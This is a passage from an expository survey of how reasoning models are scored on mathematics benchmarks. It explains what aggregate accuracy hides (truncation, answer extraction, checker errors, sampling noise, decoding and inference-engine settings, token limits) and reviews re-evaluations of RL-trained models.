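# Aggregate accuracy and per-output audits in evaluating reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks

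## What an accuracy score records and what it leaves out

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they give a final answer, and developers usually train them to do this with reinforcement learning. Most comparisons between them use mathematics, because a competition problem tends to have one short answer that a program can check quickly. A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems with an answer key, and an output is a model's complete response to one problem, including the working. The figure people quote from a benchmark is aggregate accuracy, the share of a model's outputs whose final answer the scoring program accepts. In a per-output audit, people or programs inspect each output to see how it ended, where the answer appears, whether the answer is correct, and whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

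People attach a lot of importance to small differences in aggregate accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Guo, Yang and colleagues copied OpenAI's published figure instead of running o1 themselves, because access from mainland China was difficult. The two scores therefore came from separate scoring procedures, and nobody can judge how much a 0.6-point difference means without knowing how such procedures work.

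### From prompt to score

One of the 12,500 competition problems in MATH is to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. The answer in the key is 97. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three attempts at this problem by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under a limit of 4,096 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes).

If an odd prime $p$ divides $2019^8 + 1$, then $2019^8$ leaves remainder $-1$ on division by $p$, so $p$ is one more than a multiple of 16. The only such primes below 100 are 17 and 97, and of these only 97 is a factor. One attempt used this restriction and gave 97 as its boxed answer after 1,478 tokens. Another began the same way but miscalculated the remainder of 6,241 on division by 97 as 13 instead of 33. It therefore rejected 97 and ended after 3,032 tokens with 353, which is not a factor. In the remaining attempt, the model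 tried small primes one after another and had reached 43 when it hit the limit without giving an answer.

A benchmark run scores these three attempts as 1, 0 and 0 in a series of steps, each with its own settings.

The run starts with a prompt, which for mathematics in Guo and colleagues' evaluation was the problem text followed by a request to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. The model then writes token by token until it produces a special end marker or reaches the token limit, which was 32,768 in their evaluation. Truncation means that the output is cut off at that limit, even mid-sentence.

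Next, a program called the extractor searches the text for the final answer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, designed MATH for this step by putting the final answer of every reference solution in a box, so a program can find it however much working comes before it. A checker then tests whether the extracted answer equals the one in the key. Because the same answer can be written in many ways, Hendrycks and colleagues standardised the key (probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing degree, 5x and not 5*x) and wrote a checker that ignores spaces, accepts a missing unit and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. They judged that such rules cover nearly all the equivalent forms that come up in practice. The DeepSeek checker also rounds numbers where needed and passes expressions to SymPy, a software library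 for symbolic algebra.

Last comes the averaging. Guo and colleagues drew 64 outputs for each AIME problem and 16 for each MATH problem, with some randomness in the choice of each token, since always taking the likeliest token led to repetitive text and unstable scores. The resulting figure, pass@1, is the mean of the zeros and ones,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the checker accepted the $i$-th of $k$ outputs. Averaging this over all problems gives the benchmark score. By then nothing distinguishes the botched remainder from the unfinished search through the primes.

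In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) describe the loss as the compression of several observably different outcomes into one bit. An output can reach its token limit before giving an answer, stop on its own without an answer the program can parse, or finish with a wrong answer. These failures need different remedies. A larger token limit may fix a cut-off output but won't correct a wrong answer such as 353, while an answer written outside the box needs only a better extractor.

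### The same check as a training reward

Developers also use automatic answer checking during training. Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes responses to problems with known answers, a program checks each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded responses more likely. In *Tulu 3* a correct response earned 10 and an incorrect one 0, with a deduction for drifting too far from the model as it stood before this stage. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used a version that compares each response with the others for the same question. They sampled 16 outputs per question, subtracted the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and the reward is simply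 1 or 0, each right output gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody grades the working, and the DeepSeek team deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The program that assigns these rewards is often the same kind of program as the one that later computes the benchmark score, and sometimes it applies the same rules. For MATH training problems, Lambert and colleagues reused the "flex" logic from their MATH evaluation, which tries three patterns for locating the answer. They had written it because models often ignored the requested format, and using three patterns instead of one sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points without any change to the models.

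A response earns its reward only if the model finishes it, puts the answer where the extractor reads, and gets an answer that matches the reference. Training can raise the reward by improving any of these. Lambert and colleagues gave a penalty of −10 to responses that did not reach their end marker, so a finished wrong answer received a higher reward in training than an unfinished one, although a benchmark scores both as zero. Guo and colleagues gave a separate reward for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags, with the same weight as the reward for accuracy. Both choices are reasonable, since a model that finishes and states its answer plainly is more useful than one that doesn't. But a higher score after RLVR may reflect better mathematics, better presentation, or both.

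In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that the group-comparison method used for DeepSeek-R1 amplifies whatever the checker accepts during training, including wrong answers. If the same checker then scores the benchmark, it marks those wrong answers correct and the model appears to have improved. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report the evaluation grader separately from the training grader.

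### Length, format and correctness

An auditor who opens an output looks at its length, its format and its correctness.

Length covers whether the output finished and how many tokens it used. Longer outputs are not reliably better. In the prime-factor example, the wrong answer took twice as many tokens as the right one, and Guo and colleagues concede that their model still overthinks simple questions. Accuracy doesn't measure length, so two models at 80% tie even if one writes four times as much. Jiang and colleagues treat unfinished outputs as "right-censored", a term from survival analysis that also describes a patient who is still alive when a study ends. The search that stopped at 43 might have reached 97 or gone wrong on the way, so its zero is a scoring convention. The convention is defensible, since a user with the same token limit would also have received no answer, but it makes the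 score depend on both the model and the limit. When the DeepSeek team doubled the limit partway through one training run, accuracy and response length both jumped.

Format concerns whether the answer appears where the extractor searches for it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives a clear example from a multiple-choice science benchmark. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A successor trained with RLVR ended with a sentence that had the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers credits just the trained model. On 500 questions from that benchmark, the trained model's measured gain over the base model was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with one that also accepts answers stated in the text.

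The correctness of an answer is separate from the correctness of the reasoning behind it. In judging the answer, a checker can reject a correct one (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and the answer key can also be wrong. A final-answer checker does not examine the reasoning at all. For example, a response to the prime-factor problem might show that 97 divides $2019^8 + 1$ and stop there, without ruling out anything smaller. The problem asked for the least such prime, so the working does not establish the answer, but the response still scores 1. Such an output is a faulty solution. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether it counts as a scoring error depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the aim was valid reasoning, the checker should have rejected it, so some papers call it a false positive as well. A separate name is more useful because no improvement in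 comparing final answers would catch it.

These properties are easy to confuse in practice. The box usually comes at the end, so most cut-off outputs lack one, and an auditor who only counts missing boxes will mistake truncation for bad formatting. Yang and Hou avoid this by recording how each output ended, how long it was and whether it contains a parseable answer before anyone judges whether the answer is right. If a later change of checker moves an output from wrong to correct, the record of how it ended does not change.

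### Accuracy as a product of three shares

Suppose a model writes $N$ outputs. It finishes $F$ of them, the extractor reads an answer in $R$ of the finished ones, and the checker accepts $M$ of the answers it receives. Then

$$\frac{M}{N} \;=\; \frac{F}{N}\times\frac{R}{F}\times\frac{M}{R}.$$

Accuracy is the share of outputs that finish, times the share of finished outputs whose answer the extractor reads, times the share of those answers that match the key. The product equals accuracy because the intermediate counts cancel. Jiang and colleagues use a similar formula with two factors, in which the chance of a correct completion within a token budget is the chance of finishing multiplied by the accuracy among finished outputs. The version above divides that accuracy further, into reading and matching.

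The identity assumes that cut-off outputs score zero. This is nearly always safe when answers must be boxed, though a model can state its answer and then keep checking it until it is cut off. Yang and Hou have a separate category for such outputs. The assumption is less safe with cruder ways of extracting answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response as the answer, and almost any output contains a number, whether or not it is finished.

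An example with invented figures shows the effects the factors can have. Suppose a base model and the model trained from it by RLVR (the "RL model") each generate 1,000 outputs.

| Invented example | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished | 850 | 950 |
| Finished, answer read by the extractor | 650 | 920 |
| Read, and matching the key | 400 | 560 |
| Reported accuracy | 40.0% | 56.0% |
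| Finished, but answer not read | 200 | 30 |
| Right answers among the unread | 110 | 15 |
| Accuracy counting every right answer | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy among finished outputs, counting every right answer | 60.0% | 60.5% |

Reported accuracy rose from 40% to 56%, a gain of 16 points, or a factor of 1.4. The identity splits that factor into roughly 1.12 from finishing more often, 1.27 from writing the answer where the extractor reads it, and 0.99 from matching the key. The rate of matching the key fell slightly, from 61.5% to 60.9%. A reader who saw only the two accuracy scores would probably conclude that the model had become much better at mathematics.

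An ordinary evaluation log gives the first four rows of the table if it records how outputs ended and what the extractor returned. To find the 110 and the 15, someone has to read the unread outputs. Until then, even if the checker never errs, the base model could have anywhere from 400 to 600 right answers among its finished outputs and the RL model from 560 to 590, so the reported 16-point gain could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 19. Reading those 230 outputs, out of 2,000, shows that the base model reaches 51.0% and the RL model 57.5% when every right answer is counted. The gain is therefore 6.5 points, and the other 9.5 arise because the extractor missed more of the base model's right answers than the RL model's. Published work contains gaps of this size and larger, as Lyu's science questions show.

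In the bottom row, accuracy among finished outputs barely changes, from 60.0% to 60.5%. The problems behind the 850 outputs that the base model finished and the 950 that the RL model finished may differ in difficulty, so the row does not show that RLVR taught the model only to finish and box its answers and taught it no mathematics. Jiang and colleagues warn that changing the token budget changes which responses are completed, and therefore which responses this accuracy measures. Comparing two models under the same limit raises the same problem.

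Suppose, in the same invented example, that each output belongs to a different problem, and that the RL model finishes all 850 problems that the base model finished plus 100 on which the base model ran out of tokens. Those 100 are probably harder than average. If the RL model gets 35 of them right, it must have 540 right among the 850 shared problems, or 63.5% against the base model's 60.0%. The comparison among finished outputs hides this 3.5-point gain because it includes the harder problems that only the RL model finished. If the RL model instead gets 75 of the 100 right, its shared figure drops to 500 of 850, or 58.8%, and the near-tie hides a loss. The comparison among finished outputs is a useful description, but it does not estimate the effect of the training.

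The complaint that averages hide where a system fails is older than reasoning models. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Burnell and colleagues add that testing only light-skinned faces would greatly raise the accuracy without any change in the program. As with the finished outputs, the average depends on which cases are included. They would keep averages, which allow quick comparison, but want papers to report breakdowns and item-by-item results as well. Only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully report item-by-item results, according to an analysis they cite.

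The proposed breakdowns group results mainly by features of the problems, which in mathematics would mean subject or difficulty. Such a table would be useful, but it would still count all 200 of the base model's unread answers as zeros under algebra or geometry, including the 110 that were correct.

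## Repeating the evaluation under matched settings

An evaluator can learn a lot about an accuracy score without reading any outputs, by rerunning the benchmark under recorded settings and seeing how much the score changes. Some of the change is due to chance, because the model picks tokens partly at random. The rest comes from settings that papers often leave out, such as the software that runs the model.

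### How far chance moves a score

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ problems and the model has a chance $p_i$ of giving an accepted answer to problem $i$. One output scores 1 or 0, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $K$ independent outputs divides that variance by $K$. If the problems are a random draw from a wider population of similar problems, another draw would have brought easier or harder ones, which adds the variance of the $p_i$ themselves. The score is an average over $n$ problems, so

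$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right].$$

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Sampling more outputs per problem reduces only prediction noise.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems. A model might solve half of them with probability 0.9 each and the other half with probability 0.1 each. These probabilities $p_i$ have a variance of 0.16, because each is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.09 for every problem. The standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of its variance.

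| Standard error of the score, in points | 1 output per problem | 64 outputs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 problems stand for a wider population | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Only these 30 problems matter | 5.5 | 0.7 |

The bottom row shows how much the score would vary if the model took the same exam again. Most people who quote an AIME score want to know about mathematical ability in general, so they need the top row. In that row, 64 outputs are hardly better than one, and only more problems will help. With 500 problems of the same mix, 64 outputs bring the standard error down to 1.8 points. Wang would use the bottom row only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem.

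On either reading, DeepSeek-R1's 0.6-point lead over o1 means very little. At around 80% accuracy, with 64 outputs on each of 30 fixed problems, one model's standard error can be as large as 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference can then reach 1.3 points, even if OpenAI also drew 64 outputs per problem.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide a check on the bottom row in *Evaluation is All You Need*. They tested four smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning trained to imitate R1's outputs. They ran AIME 2024 twice in the same configuration, with 64 outputs per problem, and the four scores changed by 0.0, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.0 points. The score of the invented model above would typically change by about one point between two such runs.

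The $K$ in the formula counts only independent outputs. When Sun and colleagues gave every repeat of a problem the same seed (the number that starts the random generator used to choose tokens), the score of the distilled 1.5B model (1.5 billion parameters) settled after the first output in 37 of 48 tests and after the second in the other 11, presumably because the later outputs were copies. Averaging 16 outputs made this way therefore gives a $K$ of little more than 1.

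### Comparing two models on the same problems

Claims about RLVR are usually claims about a difference between two models, whose variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Two models that take the same test tend to do poorly on the same problems, so the covariance between their scores is positive and the difference between their averages is less noisy than their separate error bars suggest. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the scores problem by problem before averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends both paired comparisons and drawing several answers per question.

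To continue the invented example, suppose RLVR leaves the easy half at 0.9 and raises the hard half from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain of 5 points overall. The 30 problems again stand for a wider population.

| Standard error of the 5-point gain, in points | 1 output per problem | 64 outputs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own random draw of 30 problems | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| Both models have the same 30 problems | 8.5 | 1.4 |

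The gain is visible only in the last cell. The chances of success vary widely between problems, but the improvement is always either 0 or 0.1, so pairing removes most of the data noise and the extra outputs then remove most of the remaining noise. For two typical models on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang finds that either pairing or averaging alone lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and that using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the data noise in paired comparisons is usually less than half the prediction noise, so drawing more outputs is worth the extra compute there.

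Leaderboards rarely show whether the gaps between ranks are statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for significance tests, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Seeds, decoding settings and hardware

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these choices matter for nine open models from early 2025. Six had 1.5 billion parameters. One of these was DeepSeek's distilled model, and the other five were versions of it that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The remaining three models had 7 billion parameters and had learned by imitation. All nine are small and old by the standards of 2026, but on a 30-problem benchmark each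 problem still counts for about 3.3 percentage points.

They first ran every model with 20 seeds on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition, 40 problems) and MATH-500, and reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper end can't be right as stated, because the standard deviation of a single run is at most 9.1 points for independent outputs on 30 fixed problems. The 15 is more likely the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds. Their later results, averaged over ten seeds, mostly show standard deviations of 3 to 7 points on AIME, which is still large when a single problem is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

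Decoding settings control how the model picks its next token. Temperature sets how often it departs from the most likely token, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give higher but less stable scores. Models tuned to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's) and lost accuracy without the template.

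The same team repeated identical evaluations on five computing clusters with different GPUs. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one of the models trained with reinforcement learning and by 6 for the distilled 7B model. Some of this variation is probably chance. An average over ten seeds still has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five such averages typically differ by about 4 points.

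Sun and colleagues found smaller effects but measured them more precisely, using 64 outputs per problem. Several versions of AIME circulate online with different descriptions of the problems' diagrams, and switching between versions changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Moving the instruction from after the problem to before it, or splitting the model across two GPUs instead of one, changed scores by less than 2 points. These effects are modest, but several can affect a comparison at once when a paper sets its own run against a figure copied from someone else's.

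Researchers differ on what "matched" should mean for decoding. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fix the same decoding budget for every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues prefer to find each model's best temperature and top-p and then keep those settings across benchmarks, because a shared temperature may suit one model better than another. But when eleven temperatures are tried on 30 problems, the best score is partly due to luck. The safest course is to tune on problems that don't count towards the score.

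### The software that runs the model

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and generates its tokens. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the engine. They kept the weights, prompts, numerical precision and GPU the same and had the model always choose the most likely token. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the Transformers library, their reference engine, and 61.87% with Ollama. Each score stayed the same to two decimal places across twelve random seeds.

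Two Ollama behaviours explain most of the gap. By default, Ollama penalises tokens that have already appeared, which is a bad idea in arithmetic because solutions have to repeat numbers. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also put an extra start-of-text marker before the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. These gains add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap. Three other engines, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, came within a quarter of a point of the reference. The gap is therefore a worst case that a careful user who knows about the defaults can mostly avoid.

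Pape and colleagues could not remove all the differences. Engines add numbers in different orders, which leads to different rounding errors, and one changed token early in a solution can change everything after it. Changing how one engine broke ties between equally likely tokens moved the same model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, by 3.5 points, or seven of its 198 questions. Such changes raised scores in some settings and lowered them in others. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that swapping a single component inside one engine, the attention backend, altered the text of 39 to 55% of outputs. Altered text often leads to the same answer, so this percentage doesn't measure how far the score moved.

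A fair comparison requires running both models on the same engine, but that is not always enough. Ollama's defaults lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 16.6 points and had almost no effect on that of Qwen3-4B, a newer small model. Qwen3-4B's lead therefore grew from 12.4 points with the reference software to 28.9 with Ollama. Readers can seldom check for this effect. Pape and colleagues looked at 2,257 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves and released no code, and only 36% of these papers named the engine.

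### Which reported gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models in one software environment, using ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for larger benchmarks. Tu and colleagues ran a similar evaluation with 32 outputs per problem, one checker and one family of prompts. Both studies tested the distilled 1.5B model and several models that other teams trained from it, so their results can be checked against each other.

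| Accuracy, % | AIME 2024, as its developers reported | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2025, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B (starting model) | – | 28.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 24.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 30.5 |

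Open-RS3 scored about 16 points lower in each re-evaluation than its developers had reported, and it no longer had a clear advantage over its starting model. DeepScaleR also scored lower than reported, but it beat its starting model by 7 or 8 points on AIME 2024 and by 6 to 8 on AIME 2025. Tu and colleagues caution that the reported figures mix different metrics and sampling budgets. The gap between a reported and a standardised score therefore shows how sensitive the score is to such choices, while the relevant comparison for judging whether training helped is with the starting model.

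In the *Sober Look* runs, STILL-3 scored 6 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024. That gain is more than twice the standard error if the 30 problems are treated as fixed, but Hochlehnert and colleagues counted it as no significant improvement. Their summary figure compares the claimed gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model. This test is too strict, because an average over ten seeds varies only about a third as much as a single run. Their conclusion about STILL-3 was still right, since Tu and colleagues found a gain of 0.3 points with 32 outputs per problem.

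RL training applied directly to a base model, without distillation first, did better. Three RL methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, and roughly doubled its score on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. On AIME 2025, the same three models scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, against 8.7% before training. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version still scored higher on MATH-500, at 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues single out Open Reasoner Zero as the one model trained with RL from a base model that consistently beat its instruction-tuned counterpart, though it scored lower on Minerva in their own results.

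They concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) gave modest gains at best and tended to overfit to AIME 2024. That was a fair reading of the models they had, but it does not hold for some stronger models in Tu and colleagues' study. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which Nvidia trained with RL from the distilled 14B model, scored 77.3% on AIME 2024 and 66.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.8% and 48.3% for its starting model. Its developers had reported scores only 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than those measured in the study.

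More recent results also favour a real effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after RL on 120 problems from four years of AIME, with 16 outputs per problem. Accuracy rose from 7.1% to 15.2% on the 2022 problems, from 10.6% to 16.0% on 2023, from 12.5% to 23.1% on 2024 and from 9.8% to 22.9% on 2025. Even the smallest gain is about two and a half times its standard error, treating the problems as fixed. The largest gain came on the newest problems, which is hard to explain by overfitting to old ones.

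Aggregates can measure more than accuracy. Tu and colleagues also reported each model's median output length. On AIME 2024, it was 16,363 tokens for the distilled 1.5B model, 14,394 for Open-RS3 and 9,780 for DeepScaleR. Open-RS3's training therefore made outputs about 12% shorter at the same accuracy. DeepScaleR was more accurate than the distilled model and used 40% fewer tokens. Its shorter outputs may also have helped its score because fewer were cut off at the token limit, but average accuracy and median length aren't enough to tell.

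Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer outputs were more often wrong, even among those that finished. Hard problems can lead to both long outputs and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that length causes the errors.

### Repeating the training as well

All of these repetitions test a finished model. Showing that one training method beats another also requires repeated training runs, because the order of the data and the outputs sampled during training differ from run to run.

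*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three runs that each trained a model with a self-training method based on majority votes and tested it on the same 175 problems. The first run gained 20 problems and lost 11, the second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. The experimenters would have reported an improvement if they had done only the first run.

In an earlier book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma estimates that detecting a gain with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about $15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true gain. Verma measured a $\sigma$ of about 5 points, so a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Hardly anyone has the computing time for that many runs. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) reports only one training run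 per method and gives computing time as the reason. Each training run took between 120 and 192 hours, and evaluating one finished model took another eight.

Some studies include a few repeats. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) used three training runs per method, which were enough to establish a 1.7-point gain for a 3B model on GSM8K. That benchmark has 1,319 test problems, and the runs differed by only about 0.3 points. The gain on AIME 2025 was slightly larger, from 4.4% to 6.7%, but could not be distinguished from the variation between runs. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) used five repeats, found standard deviations on AIME 2024 as large as the gains, and treats those results as showing only the direction of the effect. *TGRL* (2026) also used five seeds, and its method led by 3.0 to 6.9 points on AIME, but the paper describes repeating the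 evaluation, which leaves the variation between training runs unmeasured.

### Errors that repeat

Repetition reveals only errors that vary from run to run. A model that has memorised a benchmark will reproduce the answers every time, so Tu and colleagues tested for memorisation separately. They showed models the first 80% of each problem's text and let them write the rest, including the answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama model. On AIME 2025, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen answered no problems correctly.

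The drop to zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because that model solves only about 7% of AIME 2025 even when given the whole problem. The result for Qwen3-14B-Base is more convincing, since it answered 30% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 40% of the text. Reasoning alone seems unlikely to explain this when most of the question is missing. Comparing a base model with its RL-trained successor removes some of the problem, because they share whatever they memorised before RL, but RL could also make a model better at recalling what it has seen.

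Scoring errors repeat just as reliably. Pape and colleagues got twelve identical results with Ollama, which would have looked like excellent precision without a second engine for comparison. Verma scored one stored set of GSM8K outputs with three extractors and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. Each extractor would give the same figure on every rescoring, and drawing more outputs would only make the estimate of accuracy under that extractor more precise. Similarly, if all 64 outputs for a problem contain faulty solutions that are marked correct, their average is still 100%, with a standard error of zero.

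## Changing the token limit and recording how outputs end

A token limit that is too low causes the same kind of repeatable error. If a model needs about 6,000 tokens for a problem and the limit is 4,096, nearly all its outputs fail, however many the evaluator draws. An evaluator can detect this by raising the limit and checking whether the score goes up, or by recording whether each output ended with the model's end marker or was cut off at the limit.

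### A sweep of limits on grade-school problems

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems under token limits from 8 to 1,024, with all other settings fixed. The model always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding). A second sweep went up to 4,096 tokens and also recorded the mean output length. At the token limits used in both sweeps, the accuracies differ by at most one problem. The table gives the figures from the first sweep.

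| Token limit | Accuracy, % | Outputs that hit the limit, % | Mean length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 | – |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 | – |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 | – |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 | – |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 | 235.0 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | 93.25 | – | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | 93.18 | – | 293.3 |

Nearly all of the rise in the score comes between 128 and 512 tokens, and the score is flat from 1,024 tokens. At 1,024 tokens the model still gets 90 problems wrong, but only two or three of its outputs hit the limit, so the limit doesn't explain the other errors and raising it won't fix them.

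In the row for 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the outputs finished, yet 51.55% scored as correct, so at least 142 unfinished outputs received credit. Most of them had probably stated the answer before the limit stopped them, although a number in unfinished working can also match the key by chance. Splitting accuracy into finishing, reading and matching assumes that unfinished outputs score zero. That assumption fails here, so an evaluator who wants to use the split has to count these outputs separately.

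Verma also compared token limits problem by problem. On 512 of the problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 on all 1,319 problems changed seven final answers, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

The higher token limit can't easily explain even seven changes. Under greedy decoding, an output that finishes within 1,024 tokens should be identical under a higher limit, so raising the limit should affect only the two or three outputs that had hit it. The other changes probably come from rounding differences, which keep greedy decoding from being fully repeatable.

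A high token limit adds little computation on a benchmark like this, because most outputs end long before they reach it. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the mean output length by 1%, or about 3,800 tokens over the whole test set, and two runaway outputs could account for that entire increase.

In another run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, in which the model writes a block of reasoning before a separate answer. Under a 256-token limit, every output used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached the answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, against 51.55% without thinking under the same limit. The extractor must have found the numbers that matched the correct answers inside the unfinished reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether thinking helps the model, because 256 tokens were too few for it to finish reasoning and answer.

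These results come from one author's book, one small model and one easy benchmark. The token limit at which the score flattens does not carry over to harder problems. On AIME 2024, where the median output of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model is about 16,000 tokens long, a limit of 1,024 would cut off nearly every output. Verma recommends choosing a new limit for each combination of model, task, prompt and reasoning mode, using problems that don't count towards the score.

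### Competition problems

*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) tested three reasoning models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on 15 problems from AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlists, and recorded how their outputs ended. Each model attempted every problem once, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Only 12 of the 45 outputs finished, and 11 of those were right. The models' scores, between 20% and 27%, therefore mostly measured how often they finished.

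With more tokens, the other 33 outputs would probably have done much worse than 11 out of 12, because models finish easier problems sooner. On one problem, two models ran out of tokens one step from the answer. On another, QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, ran out of tokens, and the extractor took 16,777,192 from the middle of its calculation. Rathva reran the model with twice the limit, 8,192 tokens. It finished and answered 34, although its own check had just shown that 34 was wrong. The correct answer was 797.

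The study is very small, and it used model weights compressed to 4 bits, which may change how the models behave. Its counts are also not fully consistent. Rathva describes a problem on which all three models finished with the same wrong answer, but the headline figure allows only one finished wrong answer in total. The results are best read as examples of what can happen at a token limit.

A larger study could measure how accuracy changes with the token limit from a single run. The evaluator would run the benchmark with a very high limit, cut the stored outputs at 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and score the shortened texts. This works because a model normally has no information about the limit, so the limit doesn't affect what the model writes before reaching it. It doesn't work if the prompt tells the model its token budget.

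### Outputs that stop before the answer

Rathva recommends reporting the stop reason, which inference software already records, because it separates outputs that ran out of tokens from reasoning failures. This distinction is reliable only if a model that stops on its own has also finished its solution.

Many reasoning models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, then give the answer. Sometimes a model produces its end marker before closing the reasoning, so the log records a normal stop but the output has no answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found a model that did this on more than half of its problems.

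They further trained four open reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, rather than reinforcement learning. The examples contained an explanation and an answer but no tagged reasoning. They then tested the models on chemistry, code and 256 GSM8K problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the prompt and output combined.

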